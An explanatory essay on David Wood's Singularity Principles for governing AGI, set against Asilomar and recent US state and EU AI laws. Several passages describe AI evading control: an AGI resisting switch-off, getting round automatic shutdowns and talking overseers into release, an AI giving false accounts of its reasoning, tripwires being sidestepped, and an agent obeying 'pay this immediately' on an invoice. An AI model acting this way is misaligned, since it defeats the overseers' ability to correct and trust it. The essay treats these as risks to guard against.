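# David Wood's Principles for Governing the Development of AGI

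## What are the Singularity Principles, and what problem do they address?

The Singularity Principles are 21 recommendations for managing powerful new technologies. They mainly address artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds nearly every individual human across the whole range of mental tasks. The British futurist David Wood set them out in *The Singularity Principles* (2022). He proposes that developers think through what they are building and why, build it so that other people can check it, and stop if they cannot meet these conditions. He also proposes that governments back the conditions with law.

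Wood has written or co-written 13 books and chairs London Futurists, a group that holds public meetings about the future. According to Infoshare's speaker profile, *David Wood*, the group has held about 300 meetings since March 2008 and has more than 9,000 members. The principles grew out of those meetings, where discussion kept returning to two futures that technology could bring about, abundance for everyone or catastrophe. Wood first published the principles under their present name in the last chapter of *Vital Foresight* (2021), a 642-page case for transhumanism, the view that people can and should use science and technology to go beyond inherited human limits. He then decided they needed a short book of their own. In June 2022 he put a full draft online and asked for comments in *Pre-publication review* (2022), and the paperback came out on 27 July. The whole text is free to read on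 the Transpolitica website, starting with the preface, *The Singularity Principles*. Wood's priorities have since changed, and by August 2025 he put a global pause in AGI development ahead of governing AGI's arrival.

### AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity

In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, one of the book's chapters, Wood defines AGI by contrast with the AI of 2022. Systems of that time could plan a route, screen molecules for use as medicines or win games that involve bluffing, but they could fail in situations outside their training, where a person would fall back on common sense and general knowledge. An AGI would have as much of both as any human, and so would cope with surprises at least as well. The book defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human ability in all fields of reasoning. Wood later defined both terms again in *The Oligarch Control Problem*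 (2025), a post on his blog dw2, where AGI matches or outperforms nearly every individual and superintelligence outperforms humanity collectively. This sets a higher bar for superintelligence, since a machine could beat every expert in the expert's own field and still achieve less than millions of people working together.

The Singularity, briefly defined, is the emergence of AGI and the transformation of human life that follows. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Wood defines it more fully as a radical break in human history, triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, that takes perhaps a decade at most and has an outcome nobody can practically foresee. Singularity University, which runs courses on fast-improving technology, by contrast applies the word to the upheaval of single industries, as when digital photography replaced film. The futurist Ray Kurzweil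 uses it for a period in which technology changes all of human life and people themselves become mostly technological. Wood rejects the popular idea that the Singularity is the moment when an AI becomes self-aware. He is concerned with the danger from an AI's capabilities, which can be lethal without consciousness, as a cruise missile's are.

The short and long definitions differ slightly in whether they begin with AI at human level or well above it. Wood connects the two by arguing that superintelligence will probably follow soon after AGI, because each generation of AI can help design the next. If progress is slower than he expects, the world could have human-level AI for years before superintelligence, with time to adjust its rules.

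The principles also cover nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive technology (methods of altering the mind and brain). Wood expects all four to become much more powerful during the 2020s, and each could do both good and harm. Nanotechnology could supply new materials, but also cheap sensors for pervasive surveillance. Cognitive technology could speed up changes of character that once took years of meditation or therapy, but it could also be used for mind control.

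### The case for governance

Wood begins by arguing that more powerful technology has larger effects, good and bad, and so larger accidents. A stray firework can start a damaging fire, while a nuclear bomb can destroy a city. People usually handle accidents by learning from them. In the book's opening chapter, Transpolitica's *Ten essential observations*, Wood argues that some failures would be too large for this approach because recovery would be extremely hard or impossible, so the only option is to prevent them from happening at all. A good safety record offers little reassurance, since a method that worked in the past can fail once other parts of the system have changed.

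Competition makes such care less likely. Wood grants that rivalry between companies often speeds up useful invention. But if two groups each believe that the first to finish will gain a decisive advantage, both hurry and cut corners, and each hurries more when it sees the other's effort. They also keep interim results secret and spread doubt to distract observers, so outsiders struggle to judge how dangerous the work has become.

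Good intentions do not prevent this. A well-meaning developer who misunderstands a system can cause the accident he hoped to avoid, or he can give in to stronger pressures. Wood adds that suppliers of a technology have a motive to disbelieve reports of its faults. They deceive themselves as well as the public, partly because sincere denials are more convincing.

AGI makes every step of this more severe. The first company to build an AGI might become the richest and most powerful on Earth, and the first army to use one might force the others to surrender, so the incentive to race is extreme. Wood also doubts that people could monitor an AGI easily, switch it off or confine it. It would not need to be malicious to harm people, just as builders who destroy an ants' nest to make room for a shopping centre bear the ants no ill will. He concludes that people must act before an AGI exists, because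 they may be unable to act afterwards.

He did not claim to know how soon that might be, but in a podcast episode, London Futurists' *The Singularity Principles*, he put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. He argued in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* that the later date was no reason to wait, because the world knew about the threat of runaway climate change for decades before it took significant action, and new rules for AI could take hold just as slowly.

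Corner-cutting and self-deception are familiar from many industries, but the claim that an AGI would escape control has weaker support. It rests mostly on analogies with ants, chimpanzees and the side-effects of earlier inventions, which cannot show how likely such an escape is. Wood's argument does not require certainty, though. If losing control is a real possibility and nobody could reverse it, a government that waits for proof would get it only after it was too late to act.

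In Transpolitica's *No easy solutions*, Wood disputes the free-market argument that makers of dangerous robots will go bankrupt because customers prefer robots that never hurt anyone. A robot with a long record of good behaviour can fail in a new situation, and a less reliable robot can keep its market share by being cheaper. Some products, such as weapons and tools for manipulation, sell because they harm people, and others satisfy buyer and seller while damaging everyone else. Wood still wants markets to speed up the spread of beneficial AI, but under the constraint of the principles.

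### Why a technical fix would not be enough

Wood thinks that making advanced AI safe will require organisational design, economic incentives, legal frameworks and political oversight, as well as better mathematics, hardware and product design. Much AI safety work is a search for a design or mathematical method that would solve the problem. Wood doesn't expect any such fix to be enough on its own, and thinks the effort some organisations put into finding one is arguably a distraction.

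Two points elsewhere in the book are the main support for this view. The first is that philosophers, theologians, politicians and engineers would give different accounts of what benevolence towards humans requires. Engineers who wanted to build a fixed rule of benevolence into an AGI, which is an obvious safeguard, could not settle that disagreement with a theorem. The second is that a company can leave a safeguard out, so something outside the company has to make it keep its safeguards. Wood imagines a corporation that, in a hurry to build the first AGI, disables safety mechanisms it wrongly considers too strict.

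Wood also rejects the hope that people could stay in charge by merging with AI. For illustration, he suggests that if machines became a thousand times smarter, people linked to them might become only ten times smarter, because the biological brain would hold them back. And a person with superhuman intelligence could be as dangerous as a machine with it.

Calum Chace, a writer on AI and the co-host of Wood's podcast, was only partly convinced. Chace saw three routes to a good outcome: luck, success in the mathematical work on alignment (getting an AI's goals to fit human ones), or a merger of humans and machines. Wood proposed a fourth, real progress on morality itself, and cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as evidence that people can agree on general moral principles. Chace replied that the declaration is very broad and that governments often ignore it, and saw no hope of settling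 moral debates before AGI arrives. Wood suggested going step by step, starting with questions such as facial recognition and autonomous weapons. Chace has the stronger argument if the principles need a finished moral theory, but most of them need much less. For example, a company can disclose a known fault in its product, or let outsiders inspect it, before anyone settles what a good life is.

### The 21 principles

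Wood sorts the principles into four groups. For the last three, the table condenses the explanations in Transpolitica's *Solution characteristics*, *Responsible development* and *Evolution and enforcement*.

| Group | Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals and outcomes** | Question desirability | Write down the outcomes you want, and look for other ways to reach them |
| | Clarify externalities | Count the effects on people outside the project |
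| | Require peer reviews | Let independent outsiders challenge the team's assumptions |
| | Involve multiple perspectives | Bring in law, economics and human factors as well as engineering |
| | Analyse the whole system | Allow for other changes in technology, nature and society |
| | Anticipate fat tails | Plan for extremes that past data make look impossible |
| **Technological solutions** | Reject opacity | Be wary of systems whose inner workings nobody understands |
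| | Promote resilience | Prefer designs that recover from shocks |
| | Promote verifiability | Make it possible to show before release that the specification meets the goals and the system meets the specification |
| | Promote auditability | Make it possible to monitor the system in use, with alarms for odd behaviour |
| | Clarify risks to users | Tell users about known biases, weaknesses and security holes |
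| | Clarify trade-offs | Be open about compromises, such as those between rival ideas of fairness |
| **Responsible development** | Insist on accountability | Hold developers legally responsible for reckless short cuts |
| | Penalise disinformation | Punish knowing or reckless falsehoods about a technology |
| | Design for cooperation | Favour joint work on safety and open standards |
| | Analyse via simulations | Test in virtual environments before real ones |
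| | Maintain human oversight | Keep final decisions on serious matters with people |
| **Evolution and enforcement** | Build consensus regarding principles | Debate the principles widely and revise them |
| | Provide incentives to address omissions | Supply money, staff or training where practice falls short |
| | Halt development if principles not upheld | Stop work if something blocks the remedy |
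| | Consolidate progress via legal frameworks | Write the principles into law, with penalties |

### The six principles on goals and outcomes

The first group of principles addresses the difficulty of stopping projects. In Transpolitica's *Analysing goals and potential outcomes*, Wood writes that people carry on because they feel committed to finishing, think they are in a race, do not want to let down colleagues or bosses, and fear for their pay and careers. So he wants the hard questions asked before work starts, and again at regular intervals as new findings come in.

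The principle *question desirability* holds that being able to build something, or wanting to, is not a sufficient reason to build it. A team writes down its requirements, the outcomes it wants, separately from any particular solution. Wood gives the example of reducing extreme weather. One solution is to remove greenhouse gases from the atmosphere faster, but a team that focuses only on this may end up pursuing risky geo-engineering without examining the alternatives. By the same reasoning, a company that justifies AGI by the diseases it might cure would have to ask whether narrower AI could cure them. The requirements can also be challenged, because people may disagree about which outcomes are good.

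Writing down the intended outcomes makes it easier to *clarify externalities*, the effects of a project or sale on people who are not party to it. These can be harmful, like pollution, or helpful, like a vaccination that lowers the risk of infection for unvaccinated neighbours. Wood wants both kinds included in the calculation of costs and benefits, along with profit margins and time to market.

The principles *require peer reviews* and *involve multiple perspectives* concern who should examine the plans. Wood allows that skipping review can be acceptable when a team has a good track record and its project closely resembles earlier ones, but not when the project uses new technologies in new combinations. Reviewers must have no connection with the team and no private understanding that favourable reviews will be returned. They need up-to-date knowledge of what can go wrong, and they should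 come from different backgrounds and professions, because people from the same discipline tend to miss the same things. The team and its sponsors must take proper account of the reviewers' concerns, but the reviewers do not necessarily get a veto. A determined team could therefore proceed despite their objections, and Wood's account of momentum suggests that many would. Any compulsion has to come from the principles on halting and law.

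*Analysing the whole system* means asking what else will be changing when the technology arrives. Removing an unpleasant predator, for example, may cause a boom in its prey and then the loss of the plants that the prey eats. Wood warns against judging a new AI system only in today's environment, because other AI systems, some of them hostile, and new forms of hacking may be present by the time it is in use.

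*Anticipate fat tails* concerns the probability of extreme results. Many quantities follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which results cluster around an average and the standard deviation measures their spread. Only about three results in a thousand lie more than three standard deviations from the average. Someone taking one measurement a day would wait over a million years, on average, for a result more than six standard deviations away. These figures hold only if many independent influences combine to produce each result. When the influences are linked, extreme results can be far more common, and the curve then has "fat tails".

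The error can be large. Suppose a hundred independent influences each push a price up or down by one unit a day. Most of the pushes cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is ten units. If a panic then drives all hundred in the same direction, the price moves by a hundred units, or ten standard deviations, and nothing in years of calm data would have indicated that such a move was possible.

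Wood's real example comes from the financial crisis. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained the losses of a fund run on computer models by reporting "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The economists John Taylor and John Williams compared the gap between two interest rates for lending between banks with its average from December 2001 to July 2007. The gap was seven standard deviations above that average on 9 August 2007 and sixteen above it by 20 March 2008. Hidden links between institutions had caused them to get into trouble at the same time.

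Wood therefore warns against monocultures, in which everything can go wrong in the same way at once. He also says planners should ask whether they could survive total ruin, rather than how they would cope with serious harm. If they have reason to expect fat tails, they must rethink the project. He does not specify a level of risk at which they should abandon it, and for AGI they would have no earlier cases from which to estimate the risk.

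## What must developers do, and how much of it is now required?

Wood asks developers to understand their systems, check them before release, monitor them afterwards and be legally accountable for reckless shortcuts. The laws in place in 2026 require much less. California makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will start to phase in similar duties in January 2027. None of the three state laws requires developers to understand how their AI works or prove that it is safe before releasing it. The European Union will require human oversight of certain AI systems from December 2027.

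A hypothetical laboratory has built an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. The agent orders a company's supplies and pays its suppliers. The laboratory has already decided what outcomes it wants, as the principles on goals require, and now hopes to sell the agent.

### Systems that nobody understands

The principle *reject opacity* is less strict than its name suggests. A system is opaque if people can observe its results but do not understand how it produces them, and some very useful things are opaque. Doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years before researchers worked out, in 1971, how it acts on the body. Many AI systems are neural networks, and Wood writes in Transpolitica's *Special complications with artificial intelligence* that anyone who looks inside one finds only a vast collection of numbers.

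In the Transpolitica chapter on solutions, Wood tolerates an opaque system as long as people monitor it and can correct a failure before it becomes ruinous. He says they must reject the system if a failure could escalate faster than anyone could repair it. They should also resist scaling up a small opaque system to a size at which they could no longer manage its failures.

The purchasing agent could pass this test if it can spend at most $500 at a time and the bank can reverse its payments. The same neural network would fail if it moved billions of dollars between banks within seconds, because a mistake could spread before anyone noticed it. The test depends as much on what a system controls as on how well people understand it. If Wood is right that nobody could undo an AGI's escape from human control, developers who did not understand their AGI would have to reject it.

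Wood wants an explanation of an AI's decision to identify the features of the case that led to it, the training data that support it and any evidence against it. The explanation must also describe what really happened inside the system. Asking the AI to explain itself is not enough, because it can produce a plausible but false account. An advanced AI might have reasons to mislead observers, for instance to protect itself from hackers.

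### Checking the system before release

Under *Promote verifiability*, developers first show that the specification, the written description of how the system should behave, would meet their goals. They then show that the system behaves as specified. Either step can fail while the other succeeds.

Suppose the laboratory wants its agent to pay genuine suppliers what the company owes them, and writes a specification that requires it to pay any invoice with a valid order number. A thief who copies an order number onto a false invoice will receive the money. The agent has followed its specification exactly, so the laboratory must rewrite the specification. If the agent instead obeys the words "pay this immediately" on an invoice with no order number, the specification was sound and the laboratory must repair the agent. It should not release the agent with either fault.

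Wood wants developers to provide stronger evidence than a remark that the system seems to work, and to choose designs that make such evidence possible. For example, a laboratory could put a payment rule in a short conventional program that the neural network cannot bypass, because engineers can check a few hundred lines of code much more thoroughly than a neural network.

### Is full verification possible?

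An earlier chapter of the book, Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, has a section with the heading "The impossibility of full verification". This seems to make the duty pointless. Wood gives three reasons for the heading:

- Checking tools have faults and blind spots of their own, and code can change after engineers have checked it.
- Alan Turing's work of 1936 on the halting problem showed that nobody can predict everything a general-purpose program will do.
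- A system that meets its specification can still cause harm if the specification left something out.

The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no method can do this in every case. Suppose a checking program always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

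The same reasoning applies to safety. If we add a harmful action to the end of any harmless program, the new program does harm only if the original one stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs would therefore also solve the halting problem.

The heading and the principle are still compatible, because Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program but not a proof about a particular one. For example, a program limited to a thousand steps must stop. Developers can therefore choose designs they can check, which is what the principle requires. For current neural networks, there are bigger obstacles than the theorem: nobody can write a precise specification of a goal such as "be helpful", and no set of tests covers every request a user might make. Wood writes that developers should keep trying to verify their systems, but that verification can be only part of the solution.

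Wood doesn't say how much verification is enough. For the purchasing agent, monitoring and refunds can make up for what the checks miss. An AGI might leave no time for corrections. In the same chapter, Wood argues that it could resist being switched off, get round automatic shutdowns and persuade its overseers to let it out of confinement. If so, developers could not rely on the later safeguards to make up for incomplete verification, and a strict reading of the principles would forbid them from releasing the AGI.

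### Preparing for errors

Under *promote resilience*, systems should be able to recover from faults, since checks will miss some. An early example is the governor on James Watt's steam engines, which slowed an engine that was turning too fast. Wood would suspend any plan for a new technology until someone had reviewed its resilience. Reviewers of the purchasing agent would check that it stops when its spending passes a daily limit, and that stopping does not leave payments half finished.

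Automatic limits of this kind, which Wood calls tripwires, work only against dangers their designers foresaw. In Wood's example, an AI with a memory limit could store data more efficiently and so do more than the limit was meant to allow. Similarly, a thief could keep the purchasing agent under its daily limit by spreading false invoices over several weeks.

*Analyse via simulations* means looking for such surprises in a virtual environment first. The laboratory could simulate a company dealing with honest suppliers, thieves and failing banks. Wood warns that repeating the same test with little variation achieves almost nothing, and that no simulation covers everything.

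Even good results prove less than they seem to. An agent with a true error rate of one in a thousand would still have about a 5% chance of making no wrong payments in 3,000 varied trials. So even if the agent made none, and the simulation matched real life perfectly, the laboratory could not confidently rule out a thousand wrong payments in every million.

### Telling users about weaknesses

Wood accepts that any real system will probably fall short of the principles in several ways. Developers should reduce the shortfall as soon as they can, and meanwhile *clarify risks to users* by disclosing biases in the training data, known weaknesses in the algorithms, and security holes, including ways to remove the safety measures. "Users" include other developers who build the system into larger products.

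The laboratory would have to tell customers, for example, that its agent often misreads handwritten invoices. Under *Clarify trade-offs*, it would also have to tell them that stricter fraud checks delay payments to honest suppliers. Wood would generally leave such a choice to the customer, so the laboratory might let customers set how strict the checks are. This protects customers better than suppliers, who bear the delays but never see the warning or choose the setting.

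### Monitoring, liability and shared standards

Wood's principle *promote auditability* requires real-time monitoring of the agent once it is in use, with alarms that sound promptly when it departs from expected behaviour. Wood would reject any system that nobody can monitor, so the laboratory needs working alarms before it releases the agent. He would also punish an owner who fails to audit the agent or to investigate alarms promptly and objectively.

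*Insist on accountability* supplies the legal basis for this. In the Transpolitica chapter on responsible development, Wood objects to licence terms that let a software company avoid all responsibility for damage. He wants laws that reward safe methods, and regular reviews to catch companies that follow the letter of a law but defeat its purpose. The officials doing this work would need good pay, training and protection from vindictive lawsuits.

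*Penalise disinformation* applies the same approach to false claims. If an audit showed that the agent sometimes pays invoices twice and the laboratory insisted there was nothing to investigate, the laboratory would face a penalty proportional to the damage that could follow. For AGI, the penalties would have to come early, because a fine is useless after an irreversible catastrophe.

*Design for cooperation* addresses the race between developers. Wood wants public money for open technical standards, and better terms for companies that let everyone use their algorithms. A good safety test helps every laboratory when it is shared, but sharing a whole AI system is riskier because a hostile user could remove its safeguards. Wood wants developers to disclose this danger, among others.

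### Human oversight when AI writes the code

Wood expects AI to do more and more of the designing, testing and monitoring of new technology. His principle *Maintain human oversight* allows this, but requires a team of people to review and approve what the AI systems propose. Several independent AI systems should also review the proposals, because nobody should put too much trust in a single AI or a single person. People keep the final decision on any serious or contentious matter. Wood also wants people to practise making decisions without AI, for example in simulated crises, so that they do not come to depend on it.

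Extra AI reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one fault in ten. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss the same fault about once in a thousand cases. If they tend to miss the same faults, all three could miss close to one in ten. The hypothetical laboratory would therefore gain little by asking three copies of its own model to check the agent. If no person had approved the agent's payment code, the people in charge should refuse to release it.

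The principle is harder to follow when AI writes most of a laboratory's code. Suppose the laboratory's own model writes 90% of its code, and each engineer contributes 45 times as much code per day as before. The engineers mostly direct and review the model's work instead of writing code themselves.

The 90% share would not breach the principle, which concerns who approves the code, not who writes it. The growth in volume would be a bigger problem. An engineer who used to spend half an hour a day reading new code would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much. The engineers could not read all of it as closely as before and might rely on AI to pick out what deserves their attention.

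Wood's principle leaves some room for this if people still decide the serious matters, but someone first has to recognise which ones are serious. If an AI does the sorting, a dangerous change that it classes as routine may never get proper human attention. To judge the laboratory's oversight, an outsider would need to know how many changes people examined, how many they rejected and who decided which ones mattered.

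Commercial pressure makes careful review harder to maintain. Wood imagines a company whose AI writes very successful advertising messages. As revenue rises, the company gives the AI more freedom, because human reviews would slow it down.

### From the Asilomar principles to state law

Many of these ideas predate Wood's book. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles from a conference in California. It says that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, that people should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, and that AI should be safe throughout its working life, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The principles are voluntary and give designers a moral responsibility, whereas Wood wants a legal one.

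The AI researcher Bill Hibbard refused to sign the Asilomar AI Principles, whose two principles on transparency cover only the causes of harm and the use of AI in court decisions. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) argues that the public should know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system. Such disclosure would end secrecy but not what Wood calls opacity, since a company could publish every number in a neural network without anyone understanding how it works.

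The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, turned some of these ideas into law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. The incident must also involve the AI helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision or escaping control.

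Before releasing a model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. But the company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, so a vague plan is easier to comply with than a demanding one. The purchasing agent's wrong payments would fall far below the law's definition of catastrophe, even if a large company had built the agent.

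New York's law is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must then report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and fines for repeated violations rise to $3 million. The amending bill also lets a state office consider further reporting requirements.

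Illinois's SB 315 goes further. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to publish a safety plan. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result.

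Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the yearly audit independent verification, but it differs from the verification Wood proposes. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its own plan, and assesses its internal controls. Wood wants evidence that the AI itself meets its specification, and that the specification meets the goals. A yearly audit also doesn't replace the continuous monitoring that he calls auditing.

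### The European rule on human oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closest to Wood's principles on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override their output and stop them safely. It is also meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

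The rule does not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Future of Life Institute, *Article 14*). The delay does not affect the act's existing duties for general-purpose AI models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026).

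Awareness of automation bias may also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act focuses on the companies that supply AI and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. An overseer who must review hundreds of decisions a day may know about the bias and still approve them all.

Article 14 covers AI systems in use, while Wood's principle also covers their development. Article 14 would not normally apply to an AI that writes code inside a laboratory. The state laws come closer to covering that case, because they require developers' plans to address risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

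| Wood's duty | Asilomar principles (voluntary) | California, New York and Illinois | EU Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject opacity | Causes of harm and court decisions only | No | Overseers must be able to interpret the output |
| Promote resilience | General call for safety | Developers choose their own safeguards | Overseers must be able to stop the system safely |
| Promote verifiability | Where feasible | No | No |
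| Analyse via simulations | No | No | No |
| Clarify risks to users | No | Catastrophic risks only | Overseers must be able to understand its limits |
| Clarify trade-offs | No | No | No |
| Promote auditability | No | Incident reports, plus a yearly audit in Illinois | Overseers must be able to monitor it |
| Insist on accountability | Moral responsibility | Fines for breaking these laws | No |
| Penalise disinformation | No | Yes, for catastrophic risk | No |
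| Design for cooperation | Yes | Plans must explain the use of shared standards | No |
| Maintain human oversight | People choose what to delegate | Plans must cover the risk that a model evades oversight | Yes, for high-risk systems |

Other articles of the EU act set further requirements for high-risk systems. None of the texts in the table requires developers to use simulations or to disclose their design trade-offs, and only the voluntary Asilomar principles include verification of the AI itself.

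The state laws also give victims no new right to claim compensation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Reckless developers would have remained liable, as Wood wants, but careless ones could have avoided liability by publishing the two documents, much as software companies do through the licence terms he criticises.

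## Who would enforce the principles, and how would they be revised?

Wood wants elected governments to enforce the principles by law, with independent monitors to detect violations. His 2022 book does not say which body could order a halt, or what measurement would trigger one. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for safety reasons, but each did so voluntarily and on its own terms. Wood has since paid more attention to the possibility that powerful companies will refuse to obey, and he admits that he has no complete answer.

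### From a shortfall to a halt

Wood suggests that the four principles on evolution and enforcement may be the most important of the 21, because without them the others could remain wishful thinking. Three of the four form a sequence.

Suppose an audit finds that the purchasing agent's alarms work but nobody investigates them, because the laboratory has given one engineer a job that needs five. Under the principle *provide incentives to address omissions*, the first response is to supply what is missing. Wood's remedies, in the Transpolitica chapter on enforcement, include training, equipment, staff transfers, new financial incentives and changes to legal rules. In this case, the laboratory might move four engineers from product development.

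If a laboratory's managers refuse the remedy, the principle *halt development if principles not upheld* requires the laboratory to stop developing the agent until it can comply. The principle *consolidate progress via legal frameworks* makes that requirement legally binding, with penalties like those for breaking health and safety rules or misreporting a company's finances.

### Would stopping pay?

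Wood concedes that the halt may seem shocking, but defends it with the example of Toyota, where any production-line worker who noticed a significant problem could pull a cord to stop production. Output fell in the short term, but everyone focused on the fault, and quality and reliability rose. Toyota's executives concluded that the cord gave them an advantage over competitors.

An AI company might not gain in the same way. Toyota kept most of the benefit of its own stoppages, since better cars are easier to sell. If an AI company stops to prevent a catastrophe, the whole world benefits, but the company alone bears the delay and its rivals may overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do better by acting selfishly but would both be better off if they cooperated.

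An example with invented numbers shows how a law could help. Two laboratories score 3 points each if both stop to fix their safety problems, and 1 each if both carry on. If only one stops, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. Each laboratory therefore does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. A fine worth 2 points for carrying on would make stopping the better choice in both cases. Against a rival that stops, carrying on would score 2, compared with 3 for stopping. Against a rival that carries on, it would score −1, compared with 0 for stopping. But if inspectors catch only 40% of offenders, the expected fine falls to 0.8 points and carrying on is again the better choice.

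Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a company can benefit from being careful even when no law requires it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that other companies become interested in the practice once they lose recruits over it. He has an obvious interest in saying this, and he also accepts that commercial competition discourages such practices.

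Wood expects some companies to rush on regardless of the principles, because their investors have paid for a decisive lead and their budgets can buy politicians' support. He thinks only democratic politics is strong enough to oppose them. He cites American antitrust law as a precedent, since from the 1890s it reduced the power of large companies in railways, steel, tobacco, oil and telecommunications. Other laws restricted unsafe food and fraudulent medicines.

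These cases show that governments can defeat very rich companies. However, a government can still break up an oil monopoly years after it forms, while Wood believes that an AGI might leave no such second chance. Governments may also choose not to act. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

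### Trustable monitoring

Penalties work only if someone detects the violations, so Wood proposes "trustable monitoring". He sets out the idea in Transpolitica's *Trustable monitoring*, starting with the threat of weapons of mass destruction. As technology spreads, building such a weapon may take fewer skills and resources, so a handful of embittered people could do enormous harm. Wood wants the authorities to look for signs of their plans.

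Wood also supports monitoring those who risk mass destruction unintentionally, including organisations that violate the principles. He compares them to drunk drivers. Police may stop a swerving car and test the driver's breath, even though the driver means no harm and would prefer privacy.

Surveillance on this scale could be abused, so Wood proposes that one unit of the state look for dangerous projects and a separate unit oversee how it does so. Democratic institutions would supervise the second unit, and journalists, independent researchers and the courts could criticise or challenge the whole arrangement. His example is MI5, the British domestic security service, which has internal supervision and also answers to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

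Wood also mentions doctors, who see private medical records, and the voice recorders in aircraft cockpits. But he notes that patients agree to let their doctors see the records, whereas someone planning an attack will try to hide, so the monitors would have to keep some of their methods secret. Wood admits that this will alarm people who distrust officials and make them wonder what else is being concealed. He answers that senior staff must be beyond suspicion and that their secret actions must match their public statements. Ordinary citizens could not check this, so they would have to trust the overseers instead of the monitors.

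Monitoring large AI companies may require less secret surveillance than monitoring terrorists. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. This arrangement is closer to the cockpit recorder, because the company has agreed to it, but it would not reveal a project at a company that refused to let evaluators in.

### Who pays, and who regulates?

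In Transpolitica's *Key success factors*, Wood names seven principles that are likely to need public money, including the one on halting development. Companies could pay for some of the work, but he doubts that people who depend on those companies would be independent enough.

Even well-funded regulators could make bad rules, and Wood discusses the fear that "the cure will be worse than the disease" in Transpolitica's *Uplifting politics*. Critics say that regulators often do not understand new technology, that they slow companies down while foreign competitors advance, and that dominant companies can capture them and use the rules against smaller rivals. Wood thinks all three complaints have merit, but concludes that governments should recruit better regulators rather than give up on regulation. He quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wants a proper career path for technologists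 in public service, like the one public-interest lawyers already have.

Wood expects talented people to avoid working for incompetent politicians, so he wants to improve politics too. His proposals include instant fact-checking of politicians' claims, citizens' assemblies chosen at random like juries, and a "House of AI" that would suggest changes to draft laws. He also wants political parties to matter less. These reforms depend on one another and would take years, perhaps decades, which is a serious difficulty because Wood gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030.

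Calum Chace was sceptical about political agreement as well as moral theory. On the London Futurists podcast, he said that Americans could not even agree on whether a coup against their democracy was bad. Wood replied that people have to make progress quickly and that AI might help them. Voters with different values can still support the same safety inspections, but if half of them distrust the inspectors, a halt may not last beyond the next election.

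### No named body and no measurable trigger

A body strong enough to halt any project could misuse its power. Wood raises this danger in Transpolitica's *Growing a coalition of the willing*, quoting Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt. He proposes that "a coalition of the willing" make sure that projects stop if they keep violating the principles. Parliaments would adopt parts of the principles, professional groups would contribute expertise, and voters would remove politicians who break their promises. He sees key roles for the EU, the G7, parts of the UN and several other international bodies, but does not give any of them the power to order a halt.

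Spreading the work in this way limits any one authority's ability to abuse its power, but Wood recognises that it also makes it easier for everyone to leave the work to others. His remedy is to keep issuing calls to action, starting with a request that readers recommend the book to their friends.

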